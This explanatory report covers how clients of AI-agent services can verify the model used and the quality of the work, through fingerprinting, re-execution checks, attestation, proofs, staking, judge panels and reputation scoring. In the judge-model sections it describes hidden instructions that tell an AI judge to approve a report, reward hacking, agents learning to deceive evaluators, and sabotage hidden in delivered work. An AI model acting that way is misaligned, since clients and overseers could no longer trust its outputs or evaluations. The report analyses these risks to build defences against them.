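In July 2026, Bruckner showed that single-word answers can reveal differences between models. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, collecting about 326,000 answers for $34.44. The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions, averaged over the questions. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

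With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors when the threshold was set to make the two rates equal. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word requests, the rate was 10.6%. Error rates would probably be higher against a real cheat, who would choose a close relative of the promised model, whereas the impostors here were all the other models in the collection. Honest differences in how companies run the same model also make genuine models harder to distinguish from impostors. Of 34 pairs of companies serving the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

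Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackled both partial cheating and honest variation. Their auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer from the endpoint is. If the claimed model gives token *t* the probability *q*ₜ, the token's surprisal is *s*ₜ = −log *q*ₜ. The model's own probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect at that point, *H*ₜ, and its variance, σₜ². The score for the whole answer is

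*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

An answer that the claimed model wrote should score near zero. Providers choose their own temperature, which controls how varied a model's word choices are, and this choice shifts all the scores together. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the outliers that still score above 3. If a provider occasionally swaps in another model, a few outliers remain even though most answers are genuine. The alarm threshold, between five and eight outliers in 200 answers, came from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

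An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). On 26 endpoints that the team classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The older two-pile test, adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate settings, detected nothing when 10% of answers were substituted, in the conditions where the team compared the two tests.

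The audit nearly always missed one substitute. The promised model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform. On long answers, the audit detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. This is an awkward gap, since the previous release is a natural choice for a provider who wants to cheat.

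API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models. Bruckner's method needs only a trusted source of the genuine model, but it excludes models that always reason before they answer, including some of the leading ones. All these tests also require many requests to an endpoint, while the client with one $50 job sees only a finished report and cannot query the model directly. The provider's operator is better placed to run such tests on its own supplier.

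### Running the job again

If the client or an auditor has the promised model's weights, it can run the model on the same input and compare the results. The comparison is complicated because the same model often gives different outputs for the same input, even on settings that remove all deliberate randomness. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of one large Qwen model produced 80 different texts.

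The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text then differs too.

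DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, allows for this. To choose each token, a model first computes a score ℓ for every token in its vocabulary. The software then adds random noise *g*, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so an auditor that knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. The check has four steps:

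1. The provider generates its text with an agreed seed.
2. The auditor feeds the finished text through the promised model in one pass, which yields the scores at every position.
3. At each position, the auditor adds the same noise and finds the token *a* that it would have picked itself.
4. If the provider picked token *b*, the auditor records the gap δ = (ℓ[*a*] + *T*·*g*[*a*]) − (ℓ[*b*] + *T*·*g*[*b*]).

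The gap is zero if the picks match, as they do for more than 98% of tokens from an honest provider. Rounding mostly causes small gaps, because it changes the pick only when the top candidates are nearly tied. A different model causes larger or more frequent gaps. The auditor makes each pick from the text the provider produced, so an early disagreement doesn't invalidate the comparison of later tokens.

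The averaged gaps separated honest runs from heavily quantized ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A subtler shortcut, which compresses only the model's working memory, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect, which is few enough to check one customer's job rather than a supplier's general conduct. Checking also takes less GPU time than doing the work, because a GPU typically processes finished text three to five times faster than it generates new text.

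The auditor needs the weights, the seed and the provider's exact method of choosing tokens. It can do without the seed if it requests answers at temperature zero, which removes the sampling noise, but a dishonest provider could then act honestly only on those requests. For one of the three models tested, the basic version of the check failed to detect a small temperature change when honest runs came from a mix of chips.

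TOPLOC, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), compares the model's internal numbers instead of its word choices. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer, because rounding affects large values least. A polynomial of degree 127 can pass through any 128 points, so the provider needs to send only its coefficients. The record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of values. The auditor runs the text through the model again and, among other measures, counts how many of the 128 values differ in order of magnitude. The alarm threshold was 38. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 values, while runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos differed in at least 67.

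TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments, but Ong and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap. A provider can generate the text with a cheaper model, run that text once through the promised model, and record the values from that run. The record is then genuine even though the promised model wrote none of the text. The provider still has to run the promised model once, but processing existing text takes so much less compute than generating it that the provider could still save money. DiFR closes this gap by using a shared seed to check how the provider chose each token.

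Re-execution has a further drawback for the client in the example, because the auditor also has to see the source code of an unreleased program that the client already hesitated to show to one stranger.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can create a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip. When the provider loads the model, the hardware computes a hash of the software and weights. The client sends a fresh challenge, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hash with the one it expects, and sends its program over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.

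This works for closed models, because the client needs only a hash of the weights, which the developer could publish. It can also keep the source code hidden from the provider's staff. The protection adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it, and found that it reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with a single request.

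The client now has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. In 2025 several academic teams broke such defences on widely used server processors by fitting a device between the processor and its memory, in some cases with less than $1,000 of equipment. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign a statement that any machine is running any model. Older attacks infer secrets from timing and other side effects of a computation.

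Manufacturers generally answer that their designs do not cover attacks by people with physical access. That is reasonable when a bank rents machines in a guarded data centre and is worried about other tenants. It is much less reassuring here, because the machine's owner may have a motive to forge the attestation. The client is safer asking for hardware in a data centre whose operator gains nothing from the swap, and checking that the manufacturer has not revoked the chip's key.

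An attestation also covers only what the provider loaded into the sealed area. An agent that finds bugs may call testing tools and other agents outside it, and each would need its own attestation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's run

A client can use cryptography to check an output without trusting the hardware or an auditor. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that the provider cannot later match to different weights. For each job, the provider computes a proof that running the model with those weights on input *x* gives output *y*. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

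Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be far easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Ordinary multiplication takes about *n*³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *r*, compute *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and see whether they agree, which takes about 3*n*² steps. A wrong *C* almost always fails this test. For *n* = 4,096, the check takes less than a thousandth of the work of the multiplication. Proof systems extend this kind of random test to a whole model and also hide the weights.

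The provider bears the burden of computing the proof. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues listed two results for language models. One system took 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so a 2,000-token bug report would take 61 days. Another, zkLLM, handled a model with 13 billion parameters, taking 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds for the proof of one pass through the model. Ong and colleagues extrapolate zkLLM's two times to 23 days and 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, though they label the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, not make one.

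The extrapolation is too pessimistic, because a provider needs to commit to its weights only once, not once per token. Since one pass over a finished text gives the scores at every position, a single proof could in principle cover a whole answer. But proving even one pass takes more than 13 minutes for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Most proof systems also require the provider to translate the model into a restricted form of arithmetic. Ong and colleagues note that this lowers the model's quality and rules out the fast software that providers normally use. For now, these proofs suit small models and high-value decisions better than a $50 bug hunt.

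### Stakes and disputes

It takes less work to check only some jobs and financially penalize providers caught cheating. The provider deposits a stake, perhaps in a smart contract, and delivers its output. An auditor may then rerun the job, and the provider forfeits the stake if the audit shows it cheated. Auditors could record their findings publicly, for example in ERC-8004's validation registry.

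The provider may dispute the finding, and somebody then has to decide between the two. A smart contract cannot run a language model, since every computer on the blockchain would have to repeat the work. A dispute game reduces the disagreement to something tiny. Truebit, a project for outsourcing computation from blockchains, proposed such a game in 2017. It works as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor each record a hash of the computation's state after every step. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one.
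2. Both reveal their hash for the midpoint. If the hashes match, the disagreement lies in the second half. If they differ, it lies in the first half.
3. They repeat this on the remaining half until a single step is left.
4. The smart contract carries out that one step and sees who was right. The loser forfeits its stake.

Each round halves the range, so a computation of *N* steps needs about log₂ *N* rounds, or about 40 for a trillion steps. One honest auditor is enough to expose a false result, however many others approve it.

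Rounding is a problem here too, because two honest parties with different GPUs will soon record different hashes, and the contract might then punish whichever used the "wrong" chip. The game needs computations that repeat exactly. Karvonen and colleagues note that special software can achieve this as long as the model, the program and the type of chip stay the same. A marketplace would therefore have to prescribe all three. Otherwise, it could accept a statistical check such as DiFR as evidence, which tolerates different chips but requires somebody to set the threshold.

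The client also has to wait. The contract must hold both the payment and the stake until the challenge period ends, which fits poorly with x402's up-front payments.

### How often must someone check?

Let *p* be the probability that an auditor checks a job, *S* the stake, and *g* the provider's gain from cheating. If an audit always catches a cheat, who then loses the stake and the gain, a cheating provider can expect to make (1 − *p*)*g* − *pS* more than an honest one. Honesty pays when this is negative, so that

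*pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*, or equivalently *p* > *g*/(*S* + *g*).

In the example, swapping models gains the provider $5. With a stake of $100, *p* must exceed 5/105, or about 4.8%, so auditing one job in 20 is enough. The table below adds the $34 the provider would gain by skimming the program. This case assumes the provider had promised a procedure that an auditor can rerun, such as having the model read every file.

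| Gain from cheating | $20 stake | $100 stake | $500 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| $34 | 63% | 25% | 6.4% |

A large stake allows less frequent audits but ties up the provider's money. A freelancer with ten jobs in progress at $500 each would need $5,000 on deposit. The provider also mustn't be able to predict which jobs will be audited, so it should have to commit to its output, for instance by publishing a hash of it, before anyone chooses which jobs to audit.

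Real audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit catches a cheat with probability *d* and wrongly condemns an honest provider with probability α. Honesty then pays when

*p*(*d* − α)*S* > (1 − *pd*)*g*.

In Zhang and colleagues' trials with known endpoints, the two-pile text test missed 18.67% of swaps and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases. With those rates, *p* has to rise only from 4.8% to 6.2%. The greater harm is to honest providers, who would lose an average of 29 cents per job to false alarms and might lose $100 to a single one. The test may be too inaccurate to justify seizing a deposit, even if it is accurate enough for choosing a supplier.

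### Who pays the auditors when cheating is rare?

Since reading costs about a third as much as writing, rerunning the $6 job might cost an auditor $2. Suppose auditors work for bounties and keep the $100 stake of any provider they catch. If a fraction *f* of providers cheat, an audit brings in $100 × *f* on average, so it makes a profit only if *f* exceeds 2%. Once the threat of audits pushes cheating below that level, auditors lose money and stop. The audit rate then drops below 4.8%, and cheating becomes profitable again. A system like this can hold cheating at around 2% but cannot eliminate it.

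Clients could instead pay a flat fee for each audit. At $2 for one job in 20, this adds about 10 cents to the price of a job, which is small for a $50 purchase. But an auditor with a guaranteed fee can keep the $2 and approve every output without reading it, and if nearly all providers are honest, its approvals will nearly always be correct.

One remedy is to plant errors. Whoever runs the scheme secretly mixes outputs it knows to be false into the auditors' work, and an auditor that approves one loses a deposit. If a fraction *h* of audits are plants and the deposit is *D*, an auditor does better by checking when *hD* exceeds the $2 it saves by not checking. With plants in 5% of audits, a deposit just above $40 is enough. Truebit's design similarly included deliberate errors and a large prize for finding them.

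Somebody must still create the planted jobs, keep them secret and make them look real. A marketplace operator could do this and recover the cost through its commission, but then clients depend on the operator. The scheme also fails if the provider secretly runs the auditor, so the draw must include only auditors that are independent of the provider.

### What a faithful run leaves open

Even if the client has proof that the promised model read the whole program under the promised instructions, the report can still be wrong. The model may have misread a function and reported a bug that isn't there, or missed the fifth bug, and a rerun would repeat the mistake.

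A cheaper substitute model is sometimes good enough. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with the small Qwen model that one reseller seemed to have substituted for it. The two scored 44.6% and 42.9% on difficult science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. A client might never notice the swap on an easy job, but would miss bugs because of it on a hard one.

A provider can run the right weights and still deliver a worse service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. An execution check that covers every setting would catch this, but it would not show that the answers are correct, since even Google's version got about one question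 in six wrong. The client still has to find out whether the four reported bugs are real and whether there are others.

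## How can a client tell whether an output is correct?

The client can confirm each of the four reported bugs in seconds if the report includes an input that triggers it. Ruling out other bugs is much harder because the client has to account for every input the program could receive. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

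### From proofs to long-range advice

Most paid work mixes claims that are easy to check with claims that are not. The table starts with the outputs that are easiest to check.

| Output | How the client can check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | The proof may be of the wrong statement |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | The code may fail on other inputs |
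| Bug report | Reproduce each bug | The report may omit bugs |
| Factual report | Look up each claim | The report may omit facts, or its sources may be wrong |
| Advice on a pension | Wait for years and see | Bad advice may have turned out well by luck |

A client can check a factual report with less work by sampling its claims. If four of a report's 40 claims are false, a client who looks up ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim. Sampling doesn't work for omissions, because the client has no list of missing facts to sample from.

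Tomašev and colleagues treat subjectivity as a separate property of a task. If the task is to "design a compelling logo", the client has no fact to check the output against, and the researchers expect a person to supply the standard through rounds of feedback.

### Tests and proof checkers

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If *n* randomly chosen tests all pass, the client can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about 3/*n* of inputs. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. This bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests, and an intruder will search for an input that makes the program fail, even if only one in a billion does.

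A provider that has seen the tests can write code that passes them and does little else. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) therefore want newly generated tests in *AgentReputation*, their proposed design for markets in software work. They rank a check higher the more informative it is and the harder it is to manipulate. Static analysis, which scans code without running it, ranks lowest. Automated tests rank above it, and attempts by experts to break the program rank above both. They have not yet worked out how to quantify these differences.

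A formal proof can show that a program obeys a rule for every possible input. The provider writes the proof in a language a computer can read, and a proof checker confirms each step. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but the client only has to run the checker and does not need to trust the provider. A proof that the program never reads outside its own memory would rule out all bugs of that kind, including ones nobody has thought of. It would not reveal that the program accepts an empty password unless somebody had also written a rule about passwords.

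### Paying for a second report

The client could pay another provider $50 for the same job and compare the results. When a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, two providers who work independently will rarely make the same mistake, so agreement is good evidence that the answer is correct.

With bug reports, the overlap also gives an estimate of what both providers missed. Biologists count fish in a lake this way, by tagging one catch, releasing it and seeing how many fish in the next catch have tags. If one provider finds *n*₁ bugs, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* bugs appear in both reports, the estimated total is

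*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the new report lists three bugs, two of which were among the original four. The estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. The providers have found five different bugs between them, so about one is probably left to find.

The formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. In practice, both providers tend to miss the difficult ones, so the estimate is too low. The formula also assumes that the searches were independent. If both providers run the same model, they may well report the same four bugs. The formula then gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, and the client wrongly concludes that no bugs are left. An execution check can help by showing that the two providers used different models.

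### Judge models

For much open-ended work, the client has no test to run and no simple way to compare two answers, but it can ask another language model to act as a judge. The client gives the judge the task, a list of criteria and either one output to score or two to choose between. This is quick and costs far less than hiring an expert.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether model judges could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had considered better. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is only narrowly distinguishable from guessing, and no other model clearly beat chance.

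Some of the models' mistakes would be easy for a provider to exploit. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, although the instructions said not to focus on this. When they removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A provider could take advantage of this bias by echoing the client's wording.

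The benchmark's only answer key is the opinions of ten researchers. Before any discussion, their preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs, counting only the judgments they felt strongly confident about. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. For proposals closer in quality, a client might do little better by asking a human expert than by choosing at random.

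Models do much better at research when they can measure the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight research problems. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, so the gap between the two benchmarks only suggests that measurable results help. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators thought it unclear how far progress on one hard-to-check task carries over to others, since models would already be much stronger if it carried over easily.

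A provider may also try to satisfy the judge instead of the client. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the provider can hide instructions to the judge in the work, such as a line in the bug report telling any AI reader to approve the report.

A model trained on a judge's scores could plausibly learn to write reports that judges like, whether or not they are sound, even if nobody intends it. Tomašev and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting loopholes in the measure it is trained on while defeating its designers' purpose. Chishti and colleagues cite work by Niu and others showing that groups of language-model agents can learn to deceive their evaluators.

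### Five judges or one judge five times?

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. Suppose each of five judges is wrong 20% of the time and the client follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. But if the judges are copies of one model and err on the same reports, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the client gains no accuracy from the four extra judges.

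Real panels probably fall somewhere between full agreement and full independence. Suppose the judges all give the same verdict, right or wrong, on half of the reports and judge independently on the other half. The panel's error rate is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8%, or 12.9%. Extra judges help only with the independent half, so even a thousand of them would leave the error rate at 10%. Asking one model the same question many times averages out its random variation but doesn't correct the errors it makes consistently.

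Using models from different companies should help, but they may share weaknesses if they were trained on much of the same text. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy reliance on a few underlying models a "cognitive monoculture" and worry that it could make many agents fail at once. A client can measure how much two judges' errors overlap by giving both the same 100 old reports whose quality it already knows. If each judge gets 20 wrong and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on 15, the second judge adds very little.

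The voting rule also affects how often a panel makes each kind of error. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a proposed payment standard, the operator of one validator panel described a trial with Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Two models approved the work and one rejected it for lack of evidence. The panel rejected the work because two-thirds support was below the operator's threshold. With three judges, any threshold above two-thirds requires unanimity. If each judge is independently wrong 20% of the time, a unanimous panel approves only 0.8% of unsound reports but rejects 49% of sound ones. A simple majority approves 10.4% of unsound reports and rejects the same share of sound ones. Honest providers would have good reason to avoid the stricter panel, or to charge more for work it will judge.

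### Paying reviewers when nobody knows the truth

Reviewers need a reason to read carefully. Tomašev and colleagues mention rewarding those who side with the majority, but this can discourage honesty when most work is good. Suppose 90% of bug reports are sound, and a careful reviewer reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If the reviewer judges a report unsound, the chance that it really is unsound is only 31%, because sound reports are so much more common. The chance that another careful reviewer also judges it unsound is 38%. A reviewer rewarded for agreement therefore does better to approve the report, even after judging it unsound.

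Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to avoid this. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for settings where nobody can check the reviews against the truth. It pays each reviewer according to how their reports relate statistically to other reviewers' reports. The rule below is a simplified version of one that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013. It needs at least two jobs, *a* and *b*, and two reviewers, *i* and *j*. For job *a*, reviewer *i* scores

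1[*r*ᵢ(*a*) = *r*ⱼ(*a*)] − 1[*r*ᵢ(*a*) = *r*ⱼ(*b*)],

where *r*ᵢ(*a*) is reviewer *i*'s verdict on job *a*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The reviewer gains a point for matching the other's verdict on the same job and loses a point for matching the other's verdict on an unrelated job. On average, this cancels out any agreement that arises only because most reports are sound.

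In the example, careful reviewers call 74% of reports sound and 26% unsound. Suppose reviewer *i* has doubts about a report and says so. The chance of matching *j* is 38% on this job and 26% on an unrelated one, so the expected score is 0.38 − 0.26 = +0.12. If *i* approves the report instead, the expected score is 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12. Honesty now has the higher expected score, as long as *j* is honest too.

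The rule also removes the reward for approving everything. If all reviewers do that, each scores 1 − 1 = 0, while honest reviewers average only 0.065 points per job. If careful reading costs a reviewer $2 per job, a point has to be worth about $31 to cover that, and an honest reviewer will sometimes lose that much on a single job.

A more serious problem is that the rule rewards any agreement specific to a job, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the reviewers secretly arrange to approve reports with even job numbers and reject the rest, without reading any of them. They always match on the same job and match half the time on unrelated ones, so they average 0.5 points, nearly eight times the honest score.

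Reviewers that run copies of one model can get a similar advantage without conspiring. If their verdicts always agree but are no more accurate than before, they average 0.38 points, about six times as much as independent reviewers. The rule therefore gives the most points to the panels that are least useful to the client. Random assignment, which Chishti and colleagues recommend to make collusion between providers and reviewers harder, doesn't help if most of the available reviewers use the same model. Planting some reports of known quality helps more, as it does with auditors, because the client can then compare the reviewers' verdicts with the known quality instead of only with each other.

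### Holding the money until somebody decides

Checking an output gives the client more leverage if the client hasn't paid yet. Under x402, the client pays up front. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposed an Ethereum standard for escrow, in which a smart contract holds the payment until an evaluator approves the work. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, see the standard as part of a bottom-up process in which developers first built payment tools for agents, and standards for identity, reputation and escrow followed. ERC-8183 dates from February 2026 and was still a draft in late November.

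A $50 job would go through these steps:

1. The client creates the job with a description, an evaluator and an expiry time. It can name the provider now or later.
2. The parties set the price, and the client pays $50 into the contract.
3. The provider submits a reference to its work, such as a hash of the bug report.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects it, the contract refunds the client.
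5. If the evaluator has not decided by the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

The evaluator can be the client, a third party, or another smart contract that checks a proof or counts a panel's votes. The contract itself does not check whether the bugs are real, so the quality of the decision depends entirely on the evaluator.

If the client is its own evaluator, it can read the report, reject it, and keep both the report and the $50. With an outside evaluator, the client cannot take its money back before the job expires. But if that evaluator goes offline, the client gets a refund at expiry and the provider goes unpaid. The standard has no appeals. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject any work, and they suggest using reputation or stakes for valuable jobs.

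The sample code also gives the evaluator an incentive to approve work, because it pays any evaluator's fee only on approval. With a 5% fee, the evaluator earns $2.50 for approving the bug report and nothing for rejecting it, even if the rejection took longer to justify. Paying the fee in either case would remove this bias.

A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion described a simpler fraud, in which one party controls both the provider and the evaluator under different addresses. The provider submits worthless work, the evaluator approves it, and the public record looks like that of any other successful job. The client chooses the evaluator, so it can avoid this fraud if it knows an independent one. A client new to the market may have to choose its evaluator from the same pool of unknown agents as its provider.

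Tomašev and colleagues propose a form of escrow in which the work is treated as successful unless the client objects within a set period and puts up a deposit equal to the provider's. If automatic checks cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. Nobody has to pay an evaluator when the client doesn't object. However, the client may discover a bug only after the period for objecting has ended.

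### Splitting a job into checkable parts

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition" for tasks that are hard to check. Under this approach, a client should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the client keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

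This could work for much paid work. Instead of asking an agent to "find the bugs", the client could commission 200 small jobs, one for each function in the program. Each job would require either an input that makes the function break a stated rule or a proof that no such input exists, and a machine can check both. Even the pension advice has parts the client can check soon, such as the tax calculations, the fund's fees and a forecast for next year.

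The approach requires somebody to write a rule for every function, which could easily take more effort than a $50 job is worth. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for simple enough tasks, the overhead of careful delegation exceeds the value of the task.

An output can also be faulty when each of its parts is correct. One function may return a price in dollars while the next expects cents, even though each satisfies its own rule. The client can add a rule about how the functions fit together, but only if it realises it needs one. Checks may also miss deliberate sabotage. Tomašev and colleagues note that a provider can complete a task successfully and hide a weakness in the result for later use.

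Splitting therefore moves part of the difficulty from checking the answers to choosing the questions. A client that never thought of empty passwords could receive 200 valid proofs and still release a program that lets an intruder in. A provider that had worked on many similar programs might have suggested the missing rule, but the client would need a way to learn about that experience before hiring the provider.

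## How does a history of past work become a reputation?

Suppose the provider has finished ten bug-finding jobs and nine of its clients were satisfied. The client still has to use that history to decide what to do with its own $50. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe the usual arrangement, in which parties rate each other after a deal, a system combines the ratings into a score, and the score helps others decide whether to deal with the same party. The score for a given track record can vary between systems, and clients who see the same score can reasonably make different decisions.

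Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public history, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for the task at hand. The threshold depends on what the client could lose. A sound bug report is worth $100 to the client. If an unsound one only wastes the $50 price, the client should hire any provider that is more likely than not to deliver a sound one. If an unsound report would also lead the client to release a faulty program and lose another $250, the probability of success *p* has to satisfy

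100*p* − 250(1 − *p*) > 50,

which means that *p* must exceed 6/7, or about 86%.

A client that doubts a provider can also change the terms instead of refusing to hire it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of transactions for less trusted agents and requiring oversight of their work, while placing few restrictions on agents with a high reputation. The client might send such a provider only one module of the program.

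### The Beta formula

A provider that satisfied 9 of 10 clients and one that satisfied 900 of 1,000 both have a success rate of 90%, but the longer record is much better evidence. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, take this into account by starting from the assumption that every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the expected success rate is

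(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An agent with no record scores 1/2. The provider with 9 good outcomes out of 10 scores 10/12, or 83%, and the one with 900 out of 1,000 scores 901/1,002, or 90%. The cautious client, with its threshold of 86%, should therefore hire the second provider and turn down the first.

The formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a probability curve whose width shows how uncertain the estimate is. With 95% probability, the first provider's true success rate lies between 59% and 98%, and the second's between 88% and 92%. The first provider's true rate has about a one-in-three chance of being below 80%.

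The starting assumption matters only for short records. If typical providers in this market succeed 30% of the time, the client could start from that figure by using (*r* + 0.6)/(*r* + *s* + 2). The short record then scores 80% instead of 83%, while the long one still scores 90%.

In Jøsang and Ismail's system, a client can count a half-satisfactory report as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad. The system can also give more weight to expensive jobs, so that a $500 job counts ten times as much as a $50 one and a long run of trivial jobs has little effect.

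No formula can make up for ratings that clients never submit. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites a finding by Paul Resnick and others that ratings on eBay were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also closely correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and retaliated. Suppose a provider satisfies 80 of 100 clients. All 80 report it, but 10 of the other 20 keep quiet to avoid trouble. The provider then scores 81/92, or 88%, and clears the cautious client's threshold. With complete ratings, it would score 79%.

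### Giving old evidence less weight

Once an operator replaces an agent's model, the agent's old record describes a different model's work. Jøsang and Ismail discount older outcomes with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the existing totals *r* and *s* by λ. At λ = 1 all outcomes count equally, and at λ = 0 only the latest outcome counts.

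Suppose a provider completes 100 jobs without a complaint, its operator switches to a cheaper model, and the next five jobs fail. Without forgetting, the score is 101/107, or 94%, and clients will keep hiring the provider. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, the score falls from 92% to 58% over those five jobs.

The faster response also limits how much a long record can raise a score. At λ = 0.9, the weights of all past jobs never add up to more than 10, so a flawless record of any length scores at most 11/12, or 92%. The provider with 900 successes out of 1,000 loses most of the benefit of its long record. With a higher λ, it keeps more of that benefit, but its score responds more slowly to a change of model.

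If the agent's identifier includes a version number or a hash of its weights, a client could discount the agent's earlier record heavily at each update and very little in between. This would suit software better than discounting at a constant rate, because software often changes abruptly. It relies on the operator to declare updates honestly, or on an execution check to reveal them.

### EigenTrust and the opinions of trusted members

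The Beta formula doesn't determine whose ratings should count most. Jøsang and Ismail propose giving more weight to raters who have a good reputation themselves, but a rater's reputation depends on ratings from others, whose reputations must also be calculated. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) solves this circular problem for file-sharing networks by computing all the scores together.

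Each member *i* first subtracts its bad dealings with member *j* from its good ones to get a balance *s*ᵢⱼ. It treats negative balances as zero and divides each balance by the sum of all its balances. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of its trust that *i* gives to *j*. Without this step, a member could gain influence simply by reporting enormous numbers. The system then updates every member's score *t* repeatedly:

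new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *t*ᵢ + *a* *p*ⱼ.

The first term gives member *j* a share of the score of everyone who trusts it, and a larger share from those who trust it more. The second term reserves a fraction *a* of all trust for members that the system's designers trusted from the beginning. The numbers *p*ⱼ divide this reserved trust among them and are zero for everyone else.

In a network of three agents, A is the only pre-trusted member and *a* = 0.2. A's balance is 8 with B and 2 with C, so A gives them 80% and 20% of its trust. B has equal balances with A and C, so it gives each 50%. C has dealt only with B and gives it 100%. All the trust starts at A, and the scores then change as follows.

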